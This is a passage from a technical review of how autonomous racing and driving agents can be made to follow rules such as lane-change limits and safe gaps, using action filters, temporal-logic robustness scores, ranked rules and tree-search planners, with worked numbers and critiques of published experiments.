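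The filter's model of the car must also be accurate. If the road is damp and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to spare instead of 2.1. A filter that waits until 2.1 metres to intervene will let the car reach the edge of the required gap while it is still closing at about 2 metres per second. Errors in measuring the other car's position have a similar effect, so the filter needs a known limit on their size and enough extra room to cover them.

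Assumptions about other drivers can matter even more. The figure of 2.1 metres assumes that the slower car keeps its speed. Suppose the cars are travelling at 30 and 25 metres per second, and the one in front may brake to a standstill at the same 6 metres per second squared. The car behind then needs

30²/12 − 25²/12 ≈ 22.9 metres

to spare. A filter that allows for this is much safer, but the driver could hardly ever get close enough to overtake. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious filter could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever. Designers often promise only "legal safety", which excludes violations that other drivers make unavoidable.

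Another option is to accept a small risk. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of each action in small grid worlds and masks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, agents on slippery ground near lava had few accidents but not zero. When an opponent tries to catch the agent, the toolkit can assume the opponent behaves in the worst possible way and set the threshold to zero.

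Regulations for ships can conflict when more than two vessels meet. A ship might have to hold its course for one vessel and turn aside for another, which leaves no legal action. Krasowski and Althoff therefore consider only two vessels. They also tuned the time limits in their rules by hand and haven't proved that a lawful manoeuvre always exists. A filter therefore needs a default for when no action is legal, such as the policy that *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) includes in its definition of a shield.

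### Running the policy without its filter

An agent trained with forbidden actions always masked out may never learn the rule. Masked actions contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so training puts no pressure on the agent to make them unlikely. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Craftax, a survival game in which many actions are impossible at any given moment. Their best ordinary masked agent scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it.

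Training without a mask caused a different problem. The agents tried to take stairs where there were none, learned not to, and then avoided taking stairs even where they could. The probability of going down a real staircase fell from about 2% to less than 0.01%. A racing agent that loses points for illegal blocks could likewise stop making the one block it is allowed.

The remedy was to train with the mask while also teaching the network to predict which actions were possible. The agent scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions instead of the true mask. The predictions are still a filter, but the agent can use them where no true mask is supplied. Errors in this filter matter more for norms than in Craftax, where trying an impossible action harms no one else.

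*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied a closer parallel to racing, a video game in which a snake earned rewards for cutting off its rival. Agents trained with a filter learned to play better, but without it they did worse than the agent that never had one. Deducting 100 points for each blocked action didn't close the gap. The filter blocks actions that might lead to a crash later, so the agents may not have learned from the penalty which actions cause an immediate crash.

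Removing the filter gradually can help. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents trained with a filter for 1,000 episodes, after which it was either switched off or applied less and less often. Agents whose filter was removed gradually still committed some violations, but far fewer than agents that had trained without one. The filter was initially used to help agents find a rarely given reward, which may explain why the results differ from the snake's.

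Even a policy that has never broken a rule may need its filter when conditions change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes a policy that balanced a pole on a moving cart and was always safe on its original task. When the task lasted longer, the policy was almost never safe without the filter but always safe with it. A designer who keeps the filter should record how often it intervenes, because zero violations with the filter doesn't show how many the policy would have committed without it.

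## Replacing the rule with a smooth score

An action filter stops a forbidden move, but it doesn't show a planner how to turn an illegal plan into a legal one. A planner that follows gradients needs a number that rises as the plan gets closer to legal. Signal temporal logic provides such a number, called the robustness score, for any rule written in its notation. The score is positive if the behaviour follows the rule and negative if the behaviour breaks it, and its size shows by how much.

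### From a verdict to a margin

The calculation starts from measured quantities. If a defender must leave 1.5 metres, the margin at each instant is the observed gap minus 1.5 metres. The operators then combine these margins.

| Part of the rule | Score |
|---|---|
| A measured condition | Its margin |
| not φ | Minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two scores |
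| if φ then ψ | The larger of ψ's score and minus φ's score |
| always φ | The smallest score of φ over the period |
| eventually φ | The largest score of φ over the period |

Suppose the rule is "always leave 1.5 metres" and the observed gaps at three instants are 1.4, 1.1 and 1.6 metres. The margins are −0.1, −0.4 and +0.1, and the score is the smallest of them, −0.4. Widening the second gap by a centimetre raises the score by a centimetre, but widening the first gap changes nothing, even though that gap is also too small. Once the second gap passes 1.4 metres, the gradient switches abruptly to the first.

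An "if … then" rule can lead the planner to make the "if" part false instead of making the "then" part true. Suppose the defender owes room only while the attacker's front axle is ahead of the defender's mirror. If the axle is 0.2 metres ahead and the gap is 0.4 metres too small, the score is the larger of −0.2 and −0.4, which is −0.2, and its gradient depends only on the axle. The planner will therefore speed up until the attacker loses the claim to room, and leave the gap as it is. That may be fair driving, but the planner chose it only because 0.2 metres along the track is less than 0.4 metres across it.

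### Soft minimums and soft maximums

To spread the gradient over several instants, designers replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. The usual one is the log-sum-exp soft minimum,

softmin(a₁, …, a_m) = −(1/k) ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·a_m)),

where k sets the sharpness. With k at 10, the three margins give

−(1/10) ln(e¹ + e⁴ + e⁻¹) ≈ −0.4055.

Each instant's weight in the gradient is now its exponential divided by the sum of all three. The weights are about 0.05, 0.95 and 0.01, so the planner still mainly widens the worst gap, but it also widens the first one a little.

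The soft minimum is never above the true minimum. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) gives the largest possible difference as ln(m)/k, which is 0.11 metres for three instants at this sharpness. If all three gaps are 1.55 metres, the defender has kept the rule with 5 centimetres to spare, but the soft score is −0.06. The error makes the planner leave more room than the rule requires.

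The matching soft maximum errs in the other direction and can exceed the true maximum by up to ln(m)/k, according to *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a driver who gained a place unfairly must at some point drop at least 1 metre behind the rival, but is only 0.95 metres behind at each of three instants. The true score is −0.05 but the soft score is +0.06, so the planner treats the rule as satisfied when the driver has broken it.

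Gilpin and colleagues avoid this by using a weighted average for the maximum:

(a₁·e^(k·a₁) + … + a_m·e^(k·a_m)) / (e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·a_m)).

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a positive score now guarantees that the driver kept the rule. In the example, the average is −0.05. But putting "not" in front of a soft maximum changes its sign, which turns the underestimate into an overestimate. The designer must therefore first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to measured conditions, for example by changing "not eventually too close" to "always far enough away".

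A sharper approximation has a smaller error but again concentrates the gradient on one instant. *STLCG++* (2025), which describes software for computing these scores, points to the common practice in deep learning of starting with a low sharpness and raising it during training. Whatever the final value, a designer can run the exact test on the finished plan, which takes almost no computation.

### Smoothing the one-motion rule

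Counting each sideways move as a fraction makes the count smooth, but the total can misjudge both legal and illegal driving. An S-shaped function can give nearly 0 for moves well below the 0.9-metre threshold, 0.5 at the threshold, and nearly 1 for moves well above it. Suppose the planner adds up these fractions and allows a total of 1.5. With a sharpness of 10, two moves of 0.95 metres count as 0.62 each, so an illegal double block passes with a total of 1.24. A legal defence with one block of 1.5 metres and three small moves of 0.75 metres fails with a total of 1.54. Raising the sharpness to 50 corrects both errors, but the gradient for a 1.5-metre move then practically disappears, so the planner gets no guidance on how to shrink it.

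Temporal logic can express a count without adding anything up. *Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization* (Halder, Homburger and colleagues, 2025) expresses the requirement that a quantity be below 1 at least twice as "eventually low, and after that eventually low again". The score of this formula is the second-largest margin in the recording. By the same reasoning, the score of "at most one move" is the threshold minus the size of the second-largest move. If the threshold is 0.9 metres and a defender moves 1.5 metres and then 1.2, the score is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, and following the gradient to raise the score shrinks the smaller move.

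This gives guidance that the whole-number count couldn't, but it also replaces the number of moves with the size of one of them. A planner can therefore keep blocking by shrinking its second move to just under 0.9 metres, then adding a third and a fourth of the same size without penalty.

The earlier repaired test, which looks for four moments at which the defender leaves the racing line, returns and leaves again, can also wrongly find that a car driving straight has broken the one-motion rule. A plan with 30 time steps contains 27,405 ways to choose four moments in order. If the defender drives straight with an attacker close behind, every choice has a margin of 0.9 metres. A soft minimum over all of them with a sharpness of 10 subtracts ln(27,405)/10, or about 1.02 metres, which gives a score of −0.12 and so indicates a violation. A sharpness of 50 reduces the error to 0.20 metres.

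Nested formulas also dilute the gradient. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023) show in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* that the derivative passes through a series of smooth minimums and maximums, each of which multiplies it by a weight. An instant with a weight of 0.5 at each of four levels ends up with a combined weight of about 0.06.

Smoothing the score does not help establish which car moved. The Block test depends on the sideways overlap between the cars, which is a car's width minus the sideways distance between their centres. Moving the defender a centimetre towards the attacker therefore has the same effect as moving the attacker a centimetre towards the defender.

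Besides giving the wrong verdict, the smooth score can reward an innocent defender for blocking. In the case where the defender drives straight at +1.0 metres while the attacker weaves between −1.0 and +0.5, cars 1.8 metres wide overlap by −0.2, 1.3, −0.2 and 1.3 metres, and the score for the one-motion rule is −0.2. The smallest change that raises the score is to close one of the two openings, so the gradient pushes the defender to drift 0.2 metres towards the attacker. A planner following the smooth score would therefore start to block, as would an agent trained against the yes-or-no version of the same test.

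Measuring the defender's movement from the racing line fixes this, since the attacker's weaving no longer affects the overlap. Storing both cars' positions when the attacker gains the right of way also works, but it brings back a jump. If the defender is drifting sideways at 1 metre per second and the planner uses 0.1-second steps, a tiny change in speed can shift the stored moment by one step and the stored position by 10 centimetres.

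### A smooth score with the right sign

Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, address two weaknesses of the ordinary score. One is locality, where a single instant determines the score. The other is masking, where one part of a rule hides the gradient of the rest. For n conditions joined by "and", with margins yᵢ, they use

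(cⁿ + Π max(yᵢ, 0)²)^(1/2n) − (c + (1/n) Σ min(yᵢ, 0)²)^(1/2),

where Π multiplies over the conditions, Σ adds over them, and c is a small positive constant. If any margin is negative, the product is zero, the first term equals √c and the second is larger, so the score is negative. If no margin is negative, the second term equals √c and the score can't be negative. The sign is therefore always right, however smooth the function is.

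For the margins −0.1, −0.4 and +0.1, with c = 0.01, the score is about −0.16. The two instants where the agent broke the rule receive 20% and 80% of the gradient, in proportion to their shortfalls, and the instant where it kept the rule receives none. However, the score is no longer a distance in metres.

The same work deals with violations between time steps, which a planner misses if it checks the gap only at each step. Uzun and Açıkmeşe add to the equations of motion a quantity that grows with the square of any shortfall in the gap. It ends at zero only if the gap was never too small for any length of time. Their version of "eventually" needs another small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the score is only approximate over continuous time. They suggest adding a small buffer to important limits.

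Their solver finds a plan by replacing the problem with a convex approximation around the current plan, which has no false optima to get stuck in. It solves the approximation, builds a new one around the solution and repeats. In the main test, a simulated quadrotor had to visit two moving targets and then fly through three moving gaps, each 2 metres wide. The final plan, with 32 time points, met every requirement and took 7.3 seconds, down from an initial guess of 10.

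Passing through a moving gap is similar to passing a rival, except that the planner had the formulas for the gaps' motion from the start. The experiment is good evidence that the method handles timing, but it doesn't show how the method would handle an opponent who reacts.

### Robustness as a reward

A learning agent can receive the score as its reward. In their motorway experiments, Huang and colleagues aimed to anticipate violations of three ranked rules, which concern safe distance, no-overtaking signs and traffic on the left. Their planner predicts only two seconds ahead. If the car is overtaking a long lorry when a no-overtaking sign comes within those two seconds, it may not have time to return to the right-hand lane.

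They therefore trained a critic, a neural network that predicts the total future reward from a given situation, with robustness as the main part of that reward. The planner generates possible paths and favors those leading to situations where the critic predicts a high total. They also needed a reward for progress because the robustness total otherwise shrank as the car neared its destination and had fewer steps left. The weights were 10 for robustness and 8 for progress.

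The team trained on 100 recorded scenes from German motorways for 20,000 steps per rule, and added the no-overtaking signs by hand. With a sign at 300 metres, a planner that used the score directly began to avoid the left lane at 250 metres. The critic's values began to fall at about 230 metres, earlier in the left lane than in the right.

For the safe-distance rule, the critic's predictions eventually accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual totals, but for the rule against driving faster than traffic to the left, they stayed erratic. That rule depends on the speeds of several other vehicles, so the critic's difficulty with it is a bad sign for racing. Huang and colleagues report these prediction scores, average rewards and maps of the critic's values, but they don't count violations. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can learn to anticipate a breach, but not how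 many breaches this prevents.

When the raw score is the reward, a defender who leaves 3 metres earns more than one who leaves the required 1.5, so training favours leaving more room than the rule requires. Halder and colleagues' planner can avoid this. Its cost function can use either minus the score or only the amount by which the score falls below zero, and with the second option, leaving extra room doesn't lower the cost.

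### Keeping the exact rule and sampling plans

A planner that samples doesn't need a gradient, so the designer can keep the exact minimums and maximums. The method that Halder and colleagues use, model predictive path integral control, works as follows:

1. Start from a current plan and create many variations by adding random changes to its controls.
2. Simulate each variation and compute its cost S, including the exact robustness score.
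3. Give each variation a weight proportional to e^(−S/λ), where a smaller λ favours the cheapest plans more strongly.
4. Replace the current plan with the weighted average, reduce the size of the random changes and λ, and repeat.

If three variations have costs of 0, 0.3 and 0.4 and λ is 0.1, their weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the new plan is close to the one with the lowest cost. Sampling still works much better with a score than with a yes-or-no test. If every variation contains an illegal second block, a yes-or-no test adds the same cost to all of them, while a score adds the least to those with the smallest second move.

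Halder and colleagues compared this method with four others after tuning each one. Mixed-integer programming encodes every "or" and "eventually" exactly, as yes-or-no choices. The evolutionary method also samples, but adapts the spread of its samples as it goes. The table shows how many seconds each method took to settle on a plan.

| Problem | Mixed-integer | Gradient, exact score | Gradient, smooth score | Evolutionary sampling | Path integral sampling |
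|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below 1 at least twice | 0.008 | 0.039 (broke the rule) | 0.104 | 0.397 | 0.024 |
| Reach a box, avoid a circle | 1.16 | 1.27 | 0.34 | 1.62 | 0.12 |
| Drive a car to three areas past five obstacles | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 79.8 | 25.1 |

On the counting problem, the gradient method with the exact score stopped at −2.5, far from compliance, but the smooth score led to a legal plan. On the hardest problem, only the sampling methods finished within an hour. Path integral sampling was the fastest method, but it needed about 3.3 million simulated drives to produce a 50-step plan, which is far too slow for replanning during a race.

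Using the exact score takes a lot of computing when an agent has to keep replanning. In *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated ten-second missions in which a rover had to avoid obstacles and reach certain areas on time, replanning every hundredth of a second. Two planners that put the exact score in the cost function took between 90 and 1,061 seconds of computing per mission, and 55% to 100% of their runs satisfied the rules, depending on the case. They had to simulate the rest of the mission at every step, because a short plan can't show whether the rover will meet a deadline that falls after the plan ends.

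Zhao and colleagues' own planner replaces the rule with a smooth barrier, a shrinking region that the rover must never leave. To get within 0.5 of a target in ten seconds, for example, the rover must keep its squared distance below 9 − 0.875t at every time t. The limit is therefore a distance of 3 at the start and 0.5 at the end. The planner can check this condition over a short plan. It took 4 to 18 seconds, and all its completed runs satisfied the rules. In one case, one run out of 20 stopped because no permitted action was left.

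The barrier covers only part of temporal logic. It handles "always", "eventually" and "until" when they apply to simple conditions joined by "and", but not when one of these operators is nested inside another, as the one-motion rule requires. That rule may not need the barrier, though, because it only prohibits something and has no deadline to meet. A planner can apply the exact score to the recorded part of the straight and the next few seconds, without simulating the rest of the race.

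### Ranking the rules

When a planner can't satisfy every rule, a weighted sum of scores can let a large gain on a minor rule outweigh a breach of a major one. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, rank the rules instead, so that the planner breaks the least important ones first. Comparing exact scores by rank would be too strict, since a one-millimetre difference on the top rule would override every rule below it. They therefore round each violation to one of a few levels and encode the levels as a single whole number.

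In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. A collision has levels 0 and 1, lost progress 0 to 6, and leaving the lane 0 to 3. The packed cost is

32 × collision + 4 × lost progress + leaving the lane.

| Plan | Collision | Lost progress | Leaving the lane | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
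| Passes but doesn't get back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes and stays further out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The two lower rules can add at most 27 points, so no combination of them can outweigh a collision. The score is a weighted sum, and with large enough weights it reproduces the ranking exactly because each plan has only a few possible levels. This doesn't contradict the result that no Markov reward can express "fewest violations first, then fastest". That result concerns averages over many races, which can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

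The rounding can reverse the order of two plans when their violations of a high-ranking rule round to the same level. Using more levels reduced this error in 10,000 simulated test problems.

Halder and colleagues then ranked 12 driving rules, including giving way to an ambulance, and planned with path integral sampling in 1,750 traffic scenarios. Computing a plan took 0.38 seconds on average. Optimising one rule at a time, while holding the more important ones at their best values, took 4.9 seconds and found no acceptable plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where both methods succeeded, their plans were almost equally good. But 0.38 seconds is still longer than the planner's 0.2-second time step, so a car would need faster hardware or fewer samples.

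The choice of score barely affected the time, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.38 seconds across 11 scores, including a smooth one, but it did affect the driving. The ordinary score depends only on the worst moment, so a car that has already strayed from its lane gains nothing by returning sooner. In one scenario, the car drove off the road and never came back when its score was based only on how long a violation lasts. With the team's own score, which combines distance and duration, the car pulled over for the ambulance and quickly returned.

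A racing team could rank the enough-space and one-motion rules above track position. The planner would then never leave a rival less than a car's width to gain places, however many. It would also give up any number of places to avoid a violation that the test had detected by mistake, so ranking makes the test's accuracy more important.

The planner predicts that every other vehicle will keep its current velocity. That is a reasonable guess for three seconds of ordinary traffic, but an attacker who sees the defender move to one side will usually move to the other.

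## Planning over a simplified discrete game

A planner can account for a rival's responses by treating the race as a game in which each driver's best move depends on the other's. Solving that game with continuous steering and rules that count moves takes too long for a car that must adjust its controls dozens of times a second. Two research teams have therefore used a slow planner to choose lanes in a simplified game with only a few options per turn, and a fast controller to work out the steering and throttle.

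This design handles several difficulties that yes-or-no rules cause. The planner compares a finite list of options, so it needs no gradient. Its record of the game can include the number of moves each driver has made, and the order of turns can determine which driver must avoid the other.

### Lanes, checkpoints and legal moves

The kart study that supplied the lane-change rule, which also appeared as *Hierarchical Control for Multi-Agent Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2022), uses this two-level design. Thakkar and colleagues describe the simplified game in more detail in their later study of team races. They place checkpoints 10 to 15 metres apart along the track, with one point per lane at each. A kart's state consists of the time and the kart's last checkpoint, lane, speed range (such as 2 to 4 metres per second), tyre wear, and number of lane changes so far on the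 current straight.

In each turn, a kart picks a lane and a speed range for the next checkpoint. The planner then estimates how long the kart will take to get there. On a straight, the distance is

d = √((w·|a − a′|)² + D²),

where a and a′ are the old and new lane numbers, w is the width of a lane and D is the distance between the checkpoints. If D is 12 metres and w is 2 metres (invented values), crossing from lane 1 to lane 3 takes 12.65 metres instead of 12. At the karts' top speed of 15 metres per second, this costs about four hundredths of a second. Blocking is therefore cheap for the defender in this game too.

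Before comparing options, the planner discards:

1. speeds that the kart can't reach in the distance available, or can't hold through the bend on its worn tyres;
2. lane changes that would take the kart over its limit for the straight;
3. any lane that a rival has already chosen, if both karts would arrive there within about a tenth of a second of each other.

No option leaves the track, because every marked point is on it. The second item removes most of the options. Over four checkpoints with three lanes, a kart has 81 possible lane sequences, but only 9 contain at most one change.

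The kart that reached a checkpoint first also chooses first, so a follower sees the leader's choice before making its own. Under the third item, the follower must then go elsewhere or arrive later. This reproduces the rule that the kart behind is responsible for avoiding a collision, without a formula for deciding who is at fault.

A plan can be legal in the simplified game and still lead to a violation on the track, because the planner enforces the lane-change limit only at the checkpoints. A kart could swerve into the next lane and back between two checkpoints, and this would not count as a lane change in the game. A sweep from lane 1 to lane 3 also counts as a single change if the planner compares lanes at successive checkpoints, whereas a referee who checks 50 times a second would see two.

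### Searching the tree of moves and replies

Even this small game has too many outcomes to check them all. With three lanes and three speed ranges, each kart has up to nine options at a checkpoint. Two karts looking eight checkpoints ahead could produce up to about 1.9 quadrillion outcomes.

Monte Carlo tree search samples the more promising ones. It stores the game as a tree, in which each branch is a move and the branches that grow from it are the possible replies. It then repeats four steps:

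1. Selection: follow the moves that look best so far until reaching a position with an untried move.
2. Expansion: add that move to the tree.
3. Simulation: play the rest of the game, often with random moves, and record each driver's score.
4. Back-propagation: add the scores to the totals of every move on the path that led there.

For the first step, Huang and colleagues use a standard formula that picks the move with the highest value of

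Q/n + c√(ln N / n).

Here Q is the total score of the games in which the driver tried this move, n is the number of those games, N is the number of games through the current position, and c is a constant, set to 30. The first term is the move's average score. The second is larger for moves the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a defender has held its line in 15 simulated games, averaging −2 points, and blocked in 5, averaging −8. Holding the line gets −2 + 13.4 = 11.4 and blocking gets −8 + 23.2 = 15.2, so the search tries another block. Each further block shrinks the second term for blocking, so if blocking keeps scoring badly, the search returns to holding the line. When time runs out, the planner chooses the move the search has tried most often.

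The search can discover tactics that depend on the rule. If drivers are limited to one lane change per straight and the defender has already used its change, it must stay in its lane, so the attacker can pull out and pass in every simulated game. If the defender still has its change, the attacker ends up blocked in some simulated games and may do better to feint first. These conclusions depend on the rival obeying the rule, because the planner discards illegal moves for both drivers.

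Each planning session looks eight checkpoints ahead, or at least 80 metres. Thakkar and colleagues compare this with 25 to 30 metres for earlier planners that used continuous steering. The number of possible games still grows exponentially with the number of karts, so the planner considers only nearby karts.

### From waypoints to steering

The search produces a waypoint for each upcoming checkpoint, consisting of a target lane and speed. In the two-car study, the planner ran once a second and the controller 50 times a second. Thakkar and colleagues tried two controllers.

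One was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It earned points for driving fast, reaching checkpoints before the rival, and passing them close to the target lane and speed. It lost points for collisions and for exceeding the lane-change limit. The weights on the fairness rules were small because the waypoints were supposed to keep the agent within those rules.

The other controller solved its own small game at every step. It approximated the karts' motion with linear equations and used squared distances as costs, which made the game quick to solve. The costs encouraged the controller to approach its waypoint, keep the rival from reaching its likely waypoint, and stay clear of other karts. The controller planned only 0.06 seconds ahead, or three control steps, and had no rule about lane changes.

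The design relies on the assumption that if the waypoints obey the rules, a kart that follows them will too. The experiments give some reason to doubt this.

### Five controllers on two tracks

Thakkar and colleagues combined the tree search with each of the two controllers and compared these combinations with three alternatives. Two alternatives used the same kinds of controller to follow a fixed racing line computed before the race. The third was an end-to-end agent, which saw points along the centre of the track instead of waypoints and had to learn tactics, rules and steering together.

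Every pair of controllers raced 50 times on an oval and 50 times on a more complex track with tight U-turns and bends of changing radius. The karts were identical, and the two sides alternated starting lanes. The learned parts had trained only on ovals, in two sizes and both directions, for 8 million steps. The table gives each controller's wins in 200 races per track, added up from the head-to-head results, and its average offences per race. "Game solver" means the controller that solves a small game at every step.

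| Controller | Wins: oval | Wins: unseen track | Illegal lane changes: oval | Illegal lane changes: unseen track | At-fault collisions: oval | At-fault collisions: unseen track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, learned controller | 191 | 172 | 0.255 | 0.085 | 0.745 | 0.525 |
| Tree search, game solver | 73 | 128 | 2.17 | 0.105 | 0.54 | 0.785 |
| Fixed line, learned controller | 129 | 74 | 0.285 | 0.105 | 0.915 | 1.39 |
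| Fixed line, game solver | 37 | 46 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.275 |
| End-to-end agent | 70 | 71 | 3.305 | 0.525 | 1.33 | 1.3 |

The tree search with a learned controller won 363 of its 400 races. It made about one-thirteenth as many illegal lane changes as the end-to-end agent on the oval, and about one-sixth as many on the unseen track.

That comparison overstates the effect of the tree search on illegal lane changes, however, because the learned controller made almost as few when it followed a fixed line. The difference of 0.03 on the oval is well within chance. Most of the improvement over the end-to-end agent could therefore have come from giving the controller any sensible path to follow. The agent with the tree search did win more often, and it broke the rule no more often than the fixed-line agent, even though it overtook and defended while the fixed-line agent had little reason to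 change lanes.

The fixed line with the game solver had the best overall safety record, at 0.54 offences per race, but won only 83 of its 400 races. The solver's weights made it so cautious around other karts that it often gave way in close battles.

The two-car study's separate tables for each track are a better source for win counts than its combined table, which disagrees with them for both controllers that use the game solver. The combined table lists 25 wins for the fixed-line version against the end-to-end agent and 95 for the end-to-end agent, a total of 120 wins in 100 races. In the separate tables, the fixed-line version won 2 of those races. Some entries in the combined table appear to be in the wrong column. The team study also reports that the learned controller with tree search won 80% more two-car races than the game solver with tree search, which matches the separate tables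 (363 wins against 201) but not the combined one (363 against 169).

The average of 3.3 violations per race suggests that the software kept a running total, as the study's prose describes, rather than the count in its printed formula, which keeps resetting to zero.

### Did the end-to-end agent overfit?

The end-to-end agent won 70 races on the oval and 71 on the complex track. This doesn't fit well with Thakkar and colleagues' suggestion that it overfitted by learning tactics that work only on ovals, because it should then have done well on the oval and badly on the complex track. The learned controller on a fixed line, whose task they describe as easier to generalise, fell from 129 wins on the oval to 74 on the complex track.

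Total wins depend on how well the opponents perform on the new track, so they aren't a perfect test. Counting only races against the two controllers that use the game solver is a better test, because those controllers have no trained parts and so can't overfit to ovals.

| Learned agent | Wins over the game solvers, oval | Wins over the game solvers, unseen track |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, learned controller | 96 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
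| Fixed line, learned controller | 78 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| End-to-end agent | 66 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

The end-to-end agent's results fell the least, and a drop of nine wins could be chance. The game solvers may be better suited to one of the tracks, and following a single fixed line is a bigger handicap on a track with several reasonable lines. Even so, these results give no reason to think that the end-to-end agent in particular failed to adapt.

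The violations don't fit the explanation either. The end-to-end agent made six times as many illegal lane changes on the kind of track it had trained on as on the complex track, which it had never seen. This doesn't mean that it behaved better on the new track, because the limit on lane changes applies only on straights, and a track with fewer or shorter straights offers fewer chances to break it. Four of the five controllers made fewer illegal changes on the complex track. Dividing the violations by the number of straights, or by the number of times an attacker came close on one, would make the results from the two tracks comparable.

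The end-to-end agent's observations included its count of recent lane changes, so a lack of memory can't explain its violations. It may have learned that illegal changes increased its total reward despite the penalty. The three learned agents had the same kinds of reward and penalty but different weights, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two-level design and the weights. To separate them, a researcher could retrain the end-to-end agent on the oval with several larger penalties for lane changes. If one of these penalties reduced violations to 0.3 per race and the agent still won almost as often, the original penalty was too small. If the agent instead became timid or kept weaving, learning everything together would be a more likely cause.

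### Legal plans that arrive too late

The design itself has a weakness. The tree search with the game solver had a planner that discards illegal lane changes, yet it made 2.17 of them per race on the oval, compared with 0.03 for the same solver on a fixed line.

Thakkar and colleagues put this down to stale plans. The planner and the controller run at the same time, and the controller may change lanes while the planner is still working from an older state. In this invented example, the limit is one change per straight:

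| Time | Event | Lane changes used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The planner starts its search with the kart in lane 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 s | A rival brakes and the controller swerves into lane 1 to avoid it | 1 |
| 1.0 s | The planner delivers a route through lane 3, which was legal at 0 s | 1 |
| 1.3 s | The controller follows the route across the track | 2 |

The planner takes one second, so a kart moving at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres and may pass a checkpoint before the plan arrives. The game solver then makes the kart swerve to catch up with the new plan, and it has no lane-change rule to prevent this.

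The learned controller received its own lane-change count as an input and had been trained with a small penalty for exceeding the limit, so it could depart from part of a plan. On average, it passed checkpoints 1.26 metres from the planned lane position, compared with 0.45 metres for the game solver. The game solver followed the legal plans more closely but broke the lane-change rule more often. The small penalty seemed redundant when the planner was already checking the rules, but it may have prevented many violations by the learned controller.

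The study doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, because the two controllers differ in many other ways. In the team study, Thakkar and colleagues offer another reason for the solver's illegal lane changes, which is that its cautious settings make it move away from other karts. Caution alone can't explain the two-car result, since the solver was just as cautious on the fixed line. But caution could cause the first swerve in the table, and the stale plan could cause the second. A researcher could test whether delay causes the violations by pausing the simulation until each plan is ready and checking whether they disappear.

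*HIPC* (2026) describes the same problem in a humanoid robot whose planner runs twice a second while its controller runs at 50 steps a second. The planner starts each new plan from the robot's predicted state when that plan takes over, rather than its state when planning began. A racing planner could do the same, including the lane changes the kart will have made by then. This would account for predictable changes during the delay, but not a sudden swerve.

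*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) addresses what to do when the situation has changed by the time a plan arrives. A slow vision-language model chooses a path for a robot in a city, while a fast planner keeps proposing new ones. The robot can follow the old choice, switch to the current path closest to it, or choose among the current paths with a bias towards the old choice. In the kart example, the first method would produce the illegal second change. The other two would avoid it if the fast planner proposed only paths that are legal given the current count. The simplest safeguard is an action filter that checks the count again before the kart crosses into another lane.

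### Teams of two

In the later study, each team had two karts with the same type of controller, and the planner's objective now included the teammate's time as well as the kart's own. Every pair of teams raced 48 times on each track, and karts earned 10, 7.5, 6 and 4 points for finishing first through fourth. The table gives the results over both tracks. Each team ran 384 races in total, and its safety score is the number of at-fault collisions plus illegal lane changes per race.

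| Team | Wins | Points per race | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, learned controller | 254 | 14.93 | 1.61 |
| End-to-end agent | 224 | 13.20 | 1.67 |
| Fixed line, learned controller | 175 | 13.51 | 2.14 |
| Tree search, game solver | 175 | 12.89 | 1.91 |
| Fixed line, game solver | 132 | 12.56 | 1.78 |

In the two-car races, the end-to-end agent's safety score was four times that of the learned controller with tree search (3.23 against 0.81). Here the two scores are only 4% apart, so on this evidence a designer who wants fewer offences in a crowded race has little reason to prefer the two-level design.

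The combined score doesn't show why the gap closed. With four karts on the track, collisions may have become more frequent and outweighed the lane changes. The end-to-end agents may also have weaved less, since these were new agents with larger networks, a different training algorithm and rewards for helping a teammate. In the fixed-line teams, both karts aimed for the same line and often ran into each other.

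The wins in these races fit the overfitting explanation better than the wins in the two-car study did. The end-to-end team won slightly more races than the tree-search team on the oval and far fewer on the complex track. Thakkar and colleagues acknowledge that neither the planner nor the controller has theoretical guarantees, so neither can rely on the other's behavior.

A kart has new reasons to block when it races for a team. In one race, a kart using tree search changed lanes and slowed down in front of a rival, which let the kart's teammate pass on the inside. The planner found this tactic without any communication between the teammates. Red Bull had asked Tsunoda to do much the same in Abu Dhabi. The tactic can be legal if the kart changes lanes only once.

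### When only one driver knows the rule

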